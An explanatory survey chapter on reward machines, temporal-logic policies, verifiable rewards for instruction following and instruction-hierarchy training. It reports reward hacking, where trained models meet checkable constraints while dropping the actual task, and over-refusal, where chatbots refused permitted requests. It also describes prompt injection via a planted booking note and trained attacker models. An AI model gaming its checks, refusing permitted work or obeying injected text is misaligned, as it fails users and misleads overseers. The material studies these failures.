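### Giving the agent the machine's state

The reward machine solves the memory problem for the scorer but not yet for the agent. At a square between the coffee and the office, the right move depends on whether the agent has coffee, which its position doesn't show. The two-weight network whose input was 0 in both contexts had the same problem.

The solution is to add the machine's state, u, to the observation, so that the policy becomes π(a | s, u). The pair (s, u) contains everything about the past that affects the reward, so the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with more states, and any standard method applies with its usual guarantees. The designer specifies in advance what to remember, which the recurrent networks and learned memory gates in the previous section had to learn.

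Toro Icarte and colleagues mostly used Q-learning and its neural-network relatives. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

    r + γ × (the highest q(s′, u′, a′) over all actions a′)

and when the attempt has ended, it uses r alone.

The machine also lets the program update its estimates for every machine state after a single step. How the agent moves around the office doesn't depend on the machine's state, and the program has the machine's full table, so it can work out what the reward and the next machine state would have been from each machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM.

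Suppose the agent reaches the office before finding any coffee, all estimates are still 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for u0, which stays at 0. CRM also updates the estimate for the same step in u1, where the step would have earned a reward of 1, and raises it to 0.5. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office.

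CRM needs a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can use experience from a policy other than the one being trained. REINFORCE and GRPO learn from attempts made by the policy they are training, so CRM can't be applied to them directly.

### How much faster learning became

In 60 runs on four office tasks, CRM quickly learned to solve all of them optimally, well ahead of ordinary Q-learning. Both methods had the machine's state in their observations, so CRM's advantage came from reusing experience, not from the memory. The gap was larger in a more complicated grid world where agents gather materials and make objects, because rewards were rarer.

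The clearest results come from a simulated running robot that received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With CRM, it averaged 9 laps per attempt by the end of training. Without CRM, the same learning algorithm still did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps, which took over three days.

A third method trained a separate policy for each move between machine states and completed about 6 laps. Each policy learned to reach the next machine state as fast as possible, so the robot ran past the turning point at full speed and had to brake. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before the turn. In the office, an agent trained with the third method also optimizes only the next step, so it goes to the nearest coffee even when using another coffee square would make the whole trip shorter.

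CRM helps when the agent, while trying to do one thing, happens to do something useful for another machine state. Its results were unreliable on a second task, where the robot had to pass a series of points and earned its large reward only at the last one. The method with separate policies did best on that task. CRM also takes more computation per step because it makes one update for every machine state.

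Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried calculating intermediate rewards from the machine. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a bonus of 1.0 for ending the attempt on a decoration while carrying coffee, equal to the original reward for a delivery. This doesn't change the best policy, because a delivery gets the same bonus on top of its own reward, and the discounted bonuses add up to 0.9 over any finished attempt, whatever the agent does. The bonuses sped up Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but didn't help in the continuous environments.

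### Rules written as formulas

A policy trained on one reward machine has learned one task. To get a network that can follow rules it never met in training, researchers often write the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", three operators do most of the work:

    F p      eventually: p holds now or at some later step
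    G p      always: p holds now and at every later step
    p U q    until: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it

The coffee rule becomes

    (not decoration) U (coffee and ((not decoration) U office))

In words, the agent avoids decorations until it reaches the coffee, then keeps avoiding them until it reaches the office. This rule matches the reward machine as long as no square holds two of these things. Adding G (not decoration) would make the rule stricter by also forbidding the agent from breaking a decoration after the delivery.

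In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) trained networks to act on formulas that the networks had not seen during training.

1. A program converts the formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite-state machine for endless sequences, and it accepts a sequence that keeps returning to certain accepting states.
2. A search finds the paths from the automaton's current state to an accepting state that the sequence can keep revisiting.
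3. The program turns each path into a series of pairs, each consisting of events to reach and events to avoid. For the coffee rule, the series is (reach coffee, avoid decorations), then (reach office, avoid decorations).
4. The network estimates how well it would do on each series from where the agent is now, and the program picks the best one.
5. The network chooses actions for that series until the automaton changes state. The program then returns to step 2.

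Training uses random series of things to reach and avoid instead of formulas, with one series per attempt. The agent earns +1 for completing the series, −1 for touching something it should avoid (which also ends the attempt), and 0 otherwise. The series start short and get longer as the network improves.

The networks' average success rates on 16 unseen formulas in three simulated environments ranged from 86 to 100 percent. In a grid of letters, networks trained on series of at most three stages succeeded on 95 percent of tasks with six stages of reaching and avoiding. Rules with many forbidden events were harder to follow, and success fell to 82 percent when the agent had to avoid five different letters on the way to a sixth.

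Estimating the value of whole series helps when one way of satisfying a formula is riskier than another. Jackermeier and Abate built a layout in which the agent had to reach either a green or a yellow zone while avoiding blue, and green was the riskier choice. Their method, DeepLTL, succeeded in 79.6 percent of attempts, compared with 9.2 percent for an earlier method that ignored the forbidden zone when choosing its target.

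### One subgoal at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, also convert the formula into an automaton, but their network, GenZ-LTL, receives only the current pair of things to reach and avoid, not the rest of the series. A longer formula therefore doesn't make the network's input less like the inputs it was trained on.

GenZ-LTL also treats forbidden events differently in training. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for a violation, a high enough chance of success can outweigh the risk of a violation. Ignoring discounting, a route with a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of violation has an expected reward of 0.2, while standing still has an expected reward of 0, so training favours the risky route. Guo and colleagues instead make avoidance a constraint. They add a second estimate, which predicts the worst violation ahead, and train the network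 to raise its chance of success while keeping that estimate in the safe range wherever a safe route exists.

Finally, GenZ-LTL simplifies the network's input. A robot among coloured zones normally has a set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL instead gives the network one set for whatever the robot must reach and one for the nearest things it must avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" can then produce identical inputs. This only works if the sensors for the different colours are alike.

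Guo and colleagues tested both systems on formulas neither had seen. Each row of the table averages four formulas. The violation rate is the share of attempts that broke the formula, and the remaining attempts ran out of time.

| Formulas | DeepLTL success | DeepLTL violations | GenZ-LTL success | GenZ-LTL violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter grid, from the DeepLTL tests | 87% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
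| Letter grid, more complex | 76% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Coloured zones, from the DeepLTL tests | 91% | 4% | 99% | 1% |
| Coloured zones, more complex | 87% | 3% | 98% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the difference, because Jackermeier and Abate reported 97 to 100 percent for DeepLTL on the same four formulas. Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from the networks' choices, which might explain some of the discrepancy. For the coloured zones, the two papers report nearly the same figures for DeepLTL.

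Some formulas also had worse results than the averages. On one of the more complex zone formulas, DeepLTL broke the rule in 12 percent of attempts. The gap between DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL widened on tasks with no end, such as visiting blue and green zones over and over while never touching yellow or magenta. In attempts ten times as long as those in training, DeepLTL's violation rate on the zone tasks was between 13 and 39 percent, depending on the formula. GenZ-LTL's was between 3 and 7 percent, which is much better but still far from never breaking the rule. Neither system has a shield to block a forbidden move that the network chooses.

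GenZ-LTL can be slower because it considers only the current subgoal, while DeepLTL can plan for what comes next. On the zone formulas from the DeepLTL tests, successful attempts took about 255 steps on average with GenZ-LTL and about 220 with DeepLTL. GenZ-LTL was faster on the more complex formulas.

### What the network learns and what the automaton tracks

In both systems, the automaton still runs at test time. It tracks which stage of the rule the agent has reached, and the program uses this to determine which events would now count as progress or as a violation. The network learns to reach a target without touching forbidden things and to estimate which available option is most promising.

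Conventional code handles the logic and the network handles movement, so the high success rates on unseen formulas are not evidence that reward taught a network the logic of "until". DeepLTL's network learns something about order, because it reads the whole series and can plan ahead. GenZ-LTL's network learns nothing about order beyond the current subgoal, yet it had the higher success rates. This is a good argument for letting an automaton keep track of the rule if the aim is to have it followed.

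### When the event detector is wrong

The automaton's record is only as accurate as the labelling function that reports events to it. The methods above assume that this function makes no mistakes, which is easy to arrange in a grid world. An airline's software can also reliably log that a tool ran, but determining whether a customer has "confirmed" a cancellation requires interpreting the customer's words.

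*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly small sensor errors matter. Its example is an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both on squares with coffee and on squares without it. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the squares, it would detect coffee correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so only 65 percent of its detections would be correct. A reward machine that accepted every detection would often move to "has coffee" too early and send the agent to the office without coffee.

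Parac and colleagues replace the single machine state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. After one detection, the belief is about 35 percent "no coffee yet" and 65 percent "has coffee", and the policy takes these probabilities as input. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine. It searches for a simple machine that explains which attempts succeeded and which failed, but it can leave records unexplained if they are probably sensor errors.

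The tests of Prob-IRM set sensor confidence, the probability that a detection is right, at 100, 90 or 80 percent. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in a task was noisy. Where coffee and mail could come in either order, both of those sensors were noisy. An earlier method that learns machines without allowing for noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as a correct, hand-written machine on most tasks, although it took longer to learn.

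With sensors at 80 percent confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but its performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. If each detection is independently correct 80 percent of the time, all five are correct only 33 percent of the time, so few records of successful attempts are accurate enough to learn from.

A simpler approach is to count an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. When detections had 80 percent confidence, a threshold of 70 percent worked well, but one of 90 percent rejected every detection, so the system learned no machine. A designer who doesn't know the sensor's error rate could easily choose the wrong threshold.

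Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random attempts. On a score that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for decorations, the one thing the agent must never touch. Even agents given the correct hand-written machine fell short of the best performance on the coffee task, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse.

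The agent's beliefs can also become too strong. If the agent stays on one square and the sensor keeps firing, the method counts each reading as new evidence, so the agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then 96 percent although nothing new has happened. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments. They also assume that the agent always knows for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded, so their results cover errors in detecting events during an attempt but not errors in judging whether it ended or succeeded.

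When the machine is learned from records, different rules can again fit the same records, even with perfect sensors. If every route to the office passes the coffee first, every successful record fits both "coffee, then office" and just "office". Prob-IRM is biased toward simple machines, so it would leave the coffee out. Unlike a network's weights, the resulting machine is short enough for a person to read and correct.

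## Rewarding language models for meeting stated constraints

The automata in the previous section kept running after training, so the network never had to keep track of the rule itself. Language models usually have only the user's words to work from, such as "use at most five sentences". During training, though, code can check each response and turn the result into a reward.

### From a sentence to a score

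The checking function for a sentence limit can be very short:

    def at_most(response, n=5):
        return 1 if count_sentences(response) <= n else 0

The counting function has to handle full stops that don't end a sentence, such as the one in "Dr. Smith". The 1 or 0 is a verifiable reward, which code computes by checking whether a response met a requirement. During training, a program adds the constraint to an ordinary request, and the checker scores the model's responses. GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

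The condition is the text of the constraint, so an eight-sentence answer is wrong only when that text is present. If training used only this constraint, the model could earn full reward by always writing short answers, whatever the instruction said. Varying the sentence limit and adding opposite constraints, such as a minimum length, reduces the reward for that habit.

IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 25 constraint types that short programs can check, including length limits, required keywords and output formats. Many requests combine several. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, add up the results:

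    reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is the result of checking constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer chooses. If every multiplier and weight is 1, a response that meets two of three constraints gets a reward of 2.

Summing the rewards for each constraint gives partial credit, but two responses that miss different constraints can earn the same total, so the total doesn't show what each got wrong. Rewarding only full compliance makes success rare. A model that meets each of five constraints half the time, independently, meets all five in about 3 percent of attempts. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, kept the all-or-nothing reward but reused some of the failures. They deleted the unmet constraints from the instruction, then trained the model on the same response as a failure under the original instruction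 and a success under the shorter one. CRM similarly reuses one step for several machine states.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model to check properties that counting words can't establish, such as whether a refusal is judgmental. They wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests in a particular style and to comply with permitted ones, including those that resemble unsafe requests.

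They broke their written policy into propositions, which are small yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. Ranking rules determined which combinations were better. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above compliance. The total reward was

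    helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the helpfulness score came from a separate reward model and each φ was a probability based on the grader's answers. A program fitted the weights w to examples so that better-ranked responses earned more. There were only about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. The largest grader judged 94 percent of propositions correctly and the smallest only 44 percent. Mu and colleagues had tuned the grader's prompts on the same 518 labelled responses used to test it, so these figures may be too high.

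Human evaluators then compared three chatbots:

| Training | No unsafe content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe content and over-refusal equally. A company that cared mainly about unsafe content would choose the chatbot trained on human ratings.

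An earlier version of that chatbot got a perfect safety score in the test but refused every permitted request. The human ratings included too few refusals ranked low because the request was permitted. The chatbot had learned a habit of refusing because its training was unbalanced, as in the two-context example.

Later work switched to checking countable constraints with code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3, an open model released in late 2024, with verifiable rewards for instruction following. Other researchers then combined code checks with model graders.

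### Code for counting, a model for judgement

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge all others, such as style. The code gives a score of 1 if a response meets all the constraints it checks, the reasoning model scores the rest the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The training set had 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each.

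The researchers first tested how often different checkers could identify which of two responses better followed an instruction. Code alone was right 49 percent of the time, the reasoning model alone 37 percent, and the combination 58 percent. Accuracy can fall below 50 percent, presumably because a checker often gives both responses the same score. The reasoning model was especially poor at checking length and keywords. Even the combined reward was noisy, but it was good enough to train on.

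All the training instructions were in English and took up a single message, but the trained models also improved at following system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer supplies before a conversation starts. An airline would normally put its written policy there. On SysBench, which tests this ability, a model based on Tülu 3 rose from 33.2 to 54.7 percent, and a smaller reasoning model based on Qwen rose from 16.9 to 26.5 percent. Both also improved at keeping to instructions in the third turn of a conversation. Even the higher score, 54.7 percent, is far too low for an agent that can cancel bookings.

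Graders remain a weak point. The experiments in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) exclude constraints that a model would have to judge, on the grounds that even the best models are often unreliable judges.

### Familiar and new constraints

A high score on IFEval could reflect a general ability to follow constraints or just practice on the 25 types it tests. To find out which, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench and another 29 for training. The test constraints include using exactly N numbers and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its 300 prompts attach these constraints to requests from real users. When IFBench came out, strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent, although even some small models scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

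The researchers then trained models on requests with constraints from IFEval and from the 29 training types. Their main run started from Tülu-DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on people's preferences but not yet put through Tülu 3's own reward training.

| Model | IFEval: 25 familiar types | IFBench: 58 new types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu-DPO, the starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 |
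| Tülu 3 as released | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Tülu-DPO after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The paper's summary reports a rise from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. In its detailed results, however, the Tülu model scores 44.6, and 45.9 is the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 31.3.

A gain of 19 points on constraint types that never appeared in training is good evidence of transfer. But the trained model still failed more than half of the new test, and its progress was uneven. Its score rose from 7 to 48 percent on constraints about words, but only from 45 to 53 percent on counting.

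IFEval scores also poorly predicted which model would do best on new constraints. Two base models with no chat training learned to reason before answering and reached about 54 percent on IFBench, but they scored about 88 on IFEval, below the Tülu model.

### What helped with new constraints

Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval requests contain at most three and IFBench requests at most two. Training on more types of constraint also helped, but mainly on constraints seen in training. Adding IFEval's own types to the 29 training types raised IFEval scores and had less effect on IFBench. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter-case or format constraints made little difference.

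Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers in the constraints. For "at most N sentences", the test used values of N from 1 to 20. Training on a disjoint range, from 20 to 40, gave consistently lower IFEval scores than training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values gave scores that were at least as good as training on the test range, and often better.

A model that had learned "at most N" as a general rule would not need practice with particular values of N, so this result suggests that the models had learned something narrower. Another possible explanation is that a limit of 30 sentences provided little training signal. Few answers run longer than that, so most responses in a group would pass, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical scores.

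The training method mattered less for new constraints than for familiar ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, whereas reward training scores the model's own attempts. When both methods started from Tülu-DPO and used the same prompts, reward training beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval, which tests the familiar constraints, but by only 1.3 points on IFBench, which tests the new ones.

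The gap between familiar and new situations is even larger for agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five simulated environments, such as a web shop or a household. Success rates rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, while the average change in the other four was between −3 and +7 points.

### Scores in 2026

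Leading models have improved a lot on IFBench since 2025. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) published results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 82.9 percent, three recent Gemini models from Google 77 to 78 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9 percent, and leading Claude models from Anthropic 54 to 59 percent. This order differed from the firm's general ranking, where Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top.

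In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its main index because the test no longer separated the best models well enough. The firm still runs it on new models. In late November, the highest score on its *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3 percent, for Grok 4.3, which failed about one prompt in six.

Newer tests leave more room for improvement. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents under many constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when all of them applied to the whole document.

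### Meeting the constraint and dropping the task

A checker for "include exactly five numbers" gives a useless answer containing five numbers the same reward as a helpful one. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models had begun to prioritise the constraint over the task. When asked how a flower shop should set its prices, in at least 972 words with certain keywords and bold text, a model just repeated the keywords in bold. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

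*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in five model settings. Training raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, while answer quality, which another model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so training made those answers worse without improving compliance.

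In Goldstein and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on Pyatkin's constraints reached the maximum reward while its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Very short answers satisfy many constraints, so the model seems to have learned the same habit of brevity that a sentence limit alone would encourage.

Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that three model judges rated 9.3 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2. A high IFBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions in the ordinary sense, which includes doing the task.

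### Paying for the task as well

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed adding a preference reward, from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If V is the reward for meeting constraints and S is the preference model's score, the final reward is

    V + 1      if V > 0 and S is above a threshold
    V − 0.5    if V > 0 and S is at or below the threshold
    V          if V is 0

With one constraint worth 1, a good answer that meets it scores 2 and a useless answer that meets it scores 0.5. A good answer that misses it scores 0, so it ranks below the useless one.

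Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, needs no extra model. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request alone and another to the request with its constraints. The probabilities of these two responses under the original model, given only the request, set the ends of a range. During training, a response that meets at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its probability lies within the range. A response above the range gets no bonus, because rewarding high probability without an upper limit led the model to write long, repetitive text.

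Goldstein and colleagues make the task part of the constraints. Their training set, LIFT-Train, includes requirements about what each part of a document must cover, and a model judges whether the response meets them. That judge had an F1 score of 0.73 when checked against human annotators, so this part of the reward is far from exact.

The table compares each remedy with a reward for constraints alone.

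| Source and model | Reward | IFBench, before and after | Answer quality, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu-DPO | Constraints only | 25.5 → 44.6 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 21.3 |
| | With preference reward | 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 31.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues, five settings | Constraints only | 27.0 → 44.9 | Rating: 4.5 → 3.0 |
| | With CALIF | 27.0 → 34.6 | Rating: 4.5 → 4.6 |
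| Goldstein and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Constraints only | 27.0 → 43.0 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 37.4 |
| | LIFT-Train | 27.0 → 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 40.1 |

AdvancedIF is a test that scores responses against detailed criteria written by experts. In all three comparisons, protecting answer quality reduced the gain on IFBench by more than half. Part of the original gain probably came from models neglecting the task, since many constraints are easier to meet that way. The LIFT comparison is the least direct, because LIFT-Train also used different requests and constraint types.

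Quality doesn't always fall. Peng and colleagues' mixed reward raised their Tülu-based model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, and their other model's score fell only slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. Their Tülu model started from an earlier stage of training, with much more room to improve at chat, so the results don't show that their reward would have prevented the fall Pyatkin and colleagues saw.

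### Rewarded and imitated rules

A model can also write its own rule before it answers. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared rewarding this with teaching it by imitation, using questions about what a person believes or will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. A useful rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

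In the imitation condition, models learned to reproduce the rules and answers in a set of examples. GPT-5 mini wrote those rules. In the reward condition, models wrote their own rules and received +2 for a correct answer or −2 for a wrong one. They received another +0.5 if the output had the required format, which included an "if" in the rule, and −0.5 if it didn't.

| Training | Average accuracy |
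| --- | --- |
| Reward, with an if–then rule before the answer | 74.2% |
| Reward, with free-form reasoning before the answer | 67.0% |
| Imitation of answers only | 66.7% |
| Imitation of rules and answers | 61.4% |

The averages cover five sizes of Qwen model on four tests. Models trained to imitate rules did worse than models trained on the answers alone, perhaps because they learned to produce the rule more than to get the answer right. On the test where reasoning length differed most, models that wrote rules still beat models restricted to short free-form reasoning, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the advantage of rewarded rules.

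The reward didn't depend on whether the rule was true or whether the model used it to reach the answer. A small model can evidently earn a high reward with a rule that doesn't help other models. When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4o mini, those from the smallest models lowered its accuracy, while those from larger models mostly raised it.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, also found that reward training worked better than imitation on tests that combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that has learned "jump twice" and "turn left" separately might have to carry out "jump twice and turn left". Rewarding only exactly correct outputs improved accuracy by a few points on most tests. On commands longer than those in training, it raised a Llama model's accuracy only from 12 to 18 percent.

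## Training language models to rank conflicting instructions

Nothing else in the conversation contradicted the constraints in the previous section, but an airline's agent reads text from several sources that may disagree. The model's maker supplies general rules, the airline supplies its written policy, the customer types requests, and the booking system returns records that can contain text from almost anyone. The instruction hierarchy is the rule that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted source.

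OpenAI's version has four ranks. System messages come from the company that provides the model, developer messages from the business that builds an application on it, user messages from the person in the conversation, and tool messages from the software the agent calls. The hierarchy can be stated as a conditional rule that the model should obey a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. This condition is harder to check than whether a passenger has flown, because no database field records it and the model has to work it out from the wording of the messages.

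### The rule as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the rule with sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

    Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if at least one response is in both sets
    Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁          otherwise

where ∩ means the responses that belong to both sets. Each rank narrows the choice if it can, and has no effect if it would leave nothing.

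Suppose a customer has already flown the outbound flight, and all that matters is whether the agent cancels or transfers and whether it responds in English or French. That gives four possible responses.

| Message | Responses that satisfy it | Responses left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The airline's developer message forbids cancelling a part-flown booking | Transfer in English or French | Transfer in English or French |
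| The customer asks for an answer in French | Cancel or transfer in French | Transfer in French |
| A note in the booking record, returned by a tool, says to cancel | Cancel in English or French | Transfer in French |

The agent follows both the airline's rule and the customer's request because they are compatible. It ignores the note, which conflicts with following both.

Applied literally, the formula sometimes discards harmless requests along with forbidden ones. If the customer asks in one message for a forbidden cancellation and for an answer in French, no remaining response satisfies the whole message, so the request for French is lost too. In Guo and colleagues' description, the model ignores only the conflicting instructions, which avoids this problem but requires someone to decide where one instruction ends and the next begins.

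The formula can also allow too much. Suppose the passenger has not flown any part of the trip and has only asked for the departure time. No higher-ranked message forbids cancelling, so the formula would have the agent follow the note in the record and cancel the booking. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which tool output can provide information for the user's task but has no authority to issue new instructions.

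### Easy tasks with generated conflicts

A model can fail a test of the hierarchy because it ranked the instructions wrongly or because the task was too hard. Guo and colleagues made the tasks easy so that the reward would depend on the ranking. One higher-ranked instruction is to include the word "kiwi", and another is to output valid JSON, a common data format. Some tasks combine two to six such constraints. Others have the model read a message and report one item from it, such as the last city mentioned, in a fixed format.

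Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, a short Python program that grades the response, and a blank for the lower-ranked message. Only the higher-ranked instruction determines what passes, so the grader remains valid whatever goes in the blank. A language model wrote the tasks and graders, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the graders that sorted these samples correctly, then reviewed those graders by hand.

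During training, a second language model fills the blank with a message intended to make the first model break the higher-ranked instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the first model, receives the grade and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The first model then makes several attempts at the finished conflict, the Python program scores them, and a policy-gradient update follows. The second model's weights never change, but its messages get harder because it tests them against a model that is improving. This probably helps keep the reward informative, because some attempts still fail.

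Several tasks forbid the model from revealing a password or PIN. A model could do well on these by refusing whenever a password comes up. This is a shortcut, a way to earn reward that bypasses a requirement of the task, and it would lead to over-refusal, which is refusing permitted requests because they resemble forbidden ones. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks where the request only looks forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message gives a password and says it is not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. These tasks serve the same purpose as the unflown bookings in the airline's training set.

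### Results for GPT-5-Mini

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on these tasks, mixed with some ordinary ones to preserve its other abilities.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping to higher-ranked instructions, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| The same, against people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System–user conflicts in realistic conversations | 84% | 95% |
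| Developer–user conflicts in realistic conversations | 83% | 95% |
| System–developer conflicts in realistic conversations | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with safety rules in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

In the test against people, 127 paid workers tried to make the models break higher-ranked instructions, revising their messages as they went. Those who succeeded against a given model and type of task shared a bounty, usually of $510. They beat the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent, although they made more attempts against the trained model, averaging 52 per task compared with 33. Only 0.4 percent of attempts on the trained model succeeded, but the 11.7 percent figure is more relevant to a company worried about a determined customer. The task types were the ones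 used in training, so this test shows resistance to new attacks on familiar rules.

Other tests provide the evidence on unfamiliar rules. The realistic conversations differed from the training tasks, and code couldn't grade them. The fall in unsafe behaviour is more striking, because most of the training tasks concerned words, formats and secrets. Guo and colleagues hypothesise, probably correctly, that unsafe requests conflict with higher-ranked safety rules, so a model that ranks instructions better also handles these requests better.

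Gains against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the model will read, varied by test. The trained model's score rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks but only from 88 to 91 percent on a public test, CyberSecEval 2.

The model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, which would arise if, for example, the airline's written policy contradicted OpenAI's general rules. Training also made it a somewhat worse chatbot. Besides the lower win rate against o1, its score on a measure of users' stylistic preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, while its science and mathematics scores barely changed. OpenAI said in its announcement that the training "maintains overall usefulness, without collapsing into over‑refusal". The results on permitted requests support the claim about refusals, but the claim about usefulness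 is slightly overstated.

Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model and used reward to train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose with training. The rate rose more slowly when a second copy of the trained model checked each response. The 94.1 percent average therefore depends on how much effort goes into the attacks.

### What happens without the permitted requests

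The researchers trained more versions without some kinds of task to see what each kind contributed. Higher scores are better in every column, and scores for permitted requests fall when a model refuses too much.

| Training tasks | Keeping to higher-ranked instructions | Permitted requests | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| All except permitted look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
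| Only combined constraints and reading tasks | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

The model trained without permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones scored higher on safety and on keeping to higher-ranked instructions, but it refused many more requests it should have granted. A developer who tested only forbidden requests would have missed these refusals and chosen this version. The chatbot that OpenAI trained on human safety ratings also had a perfect safety score but refused about 15 percent of permitted requests.

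The version in the last row was also trained without permitted look-alikes, but it refused less than the version in the middle row. Over-refusal evidently also depends on the rest of the training mix.

### Artificial conflicts between whole tasks

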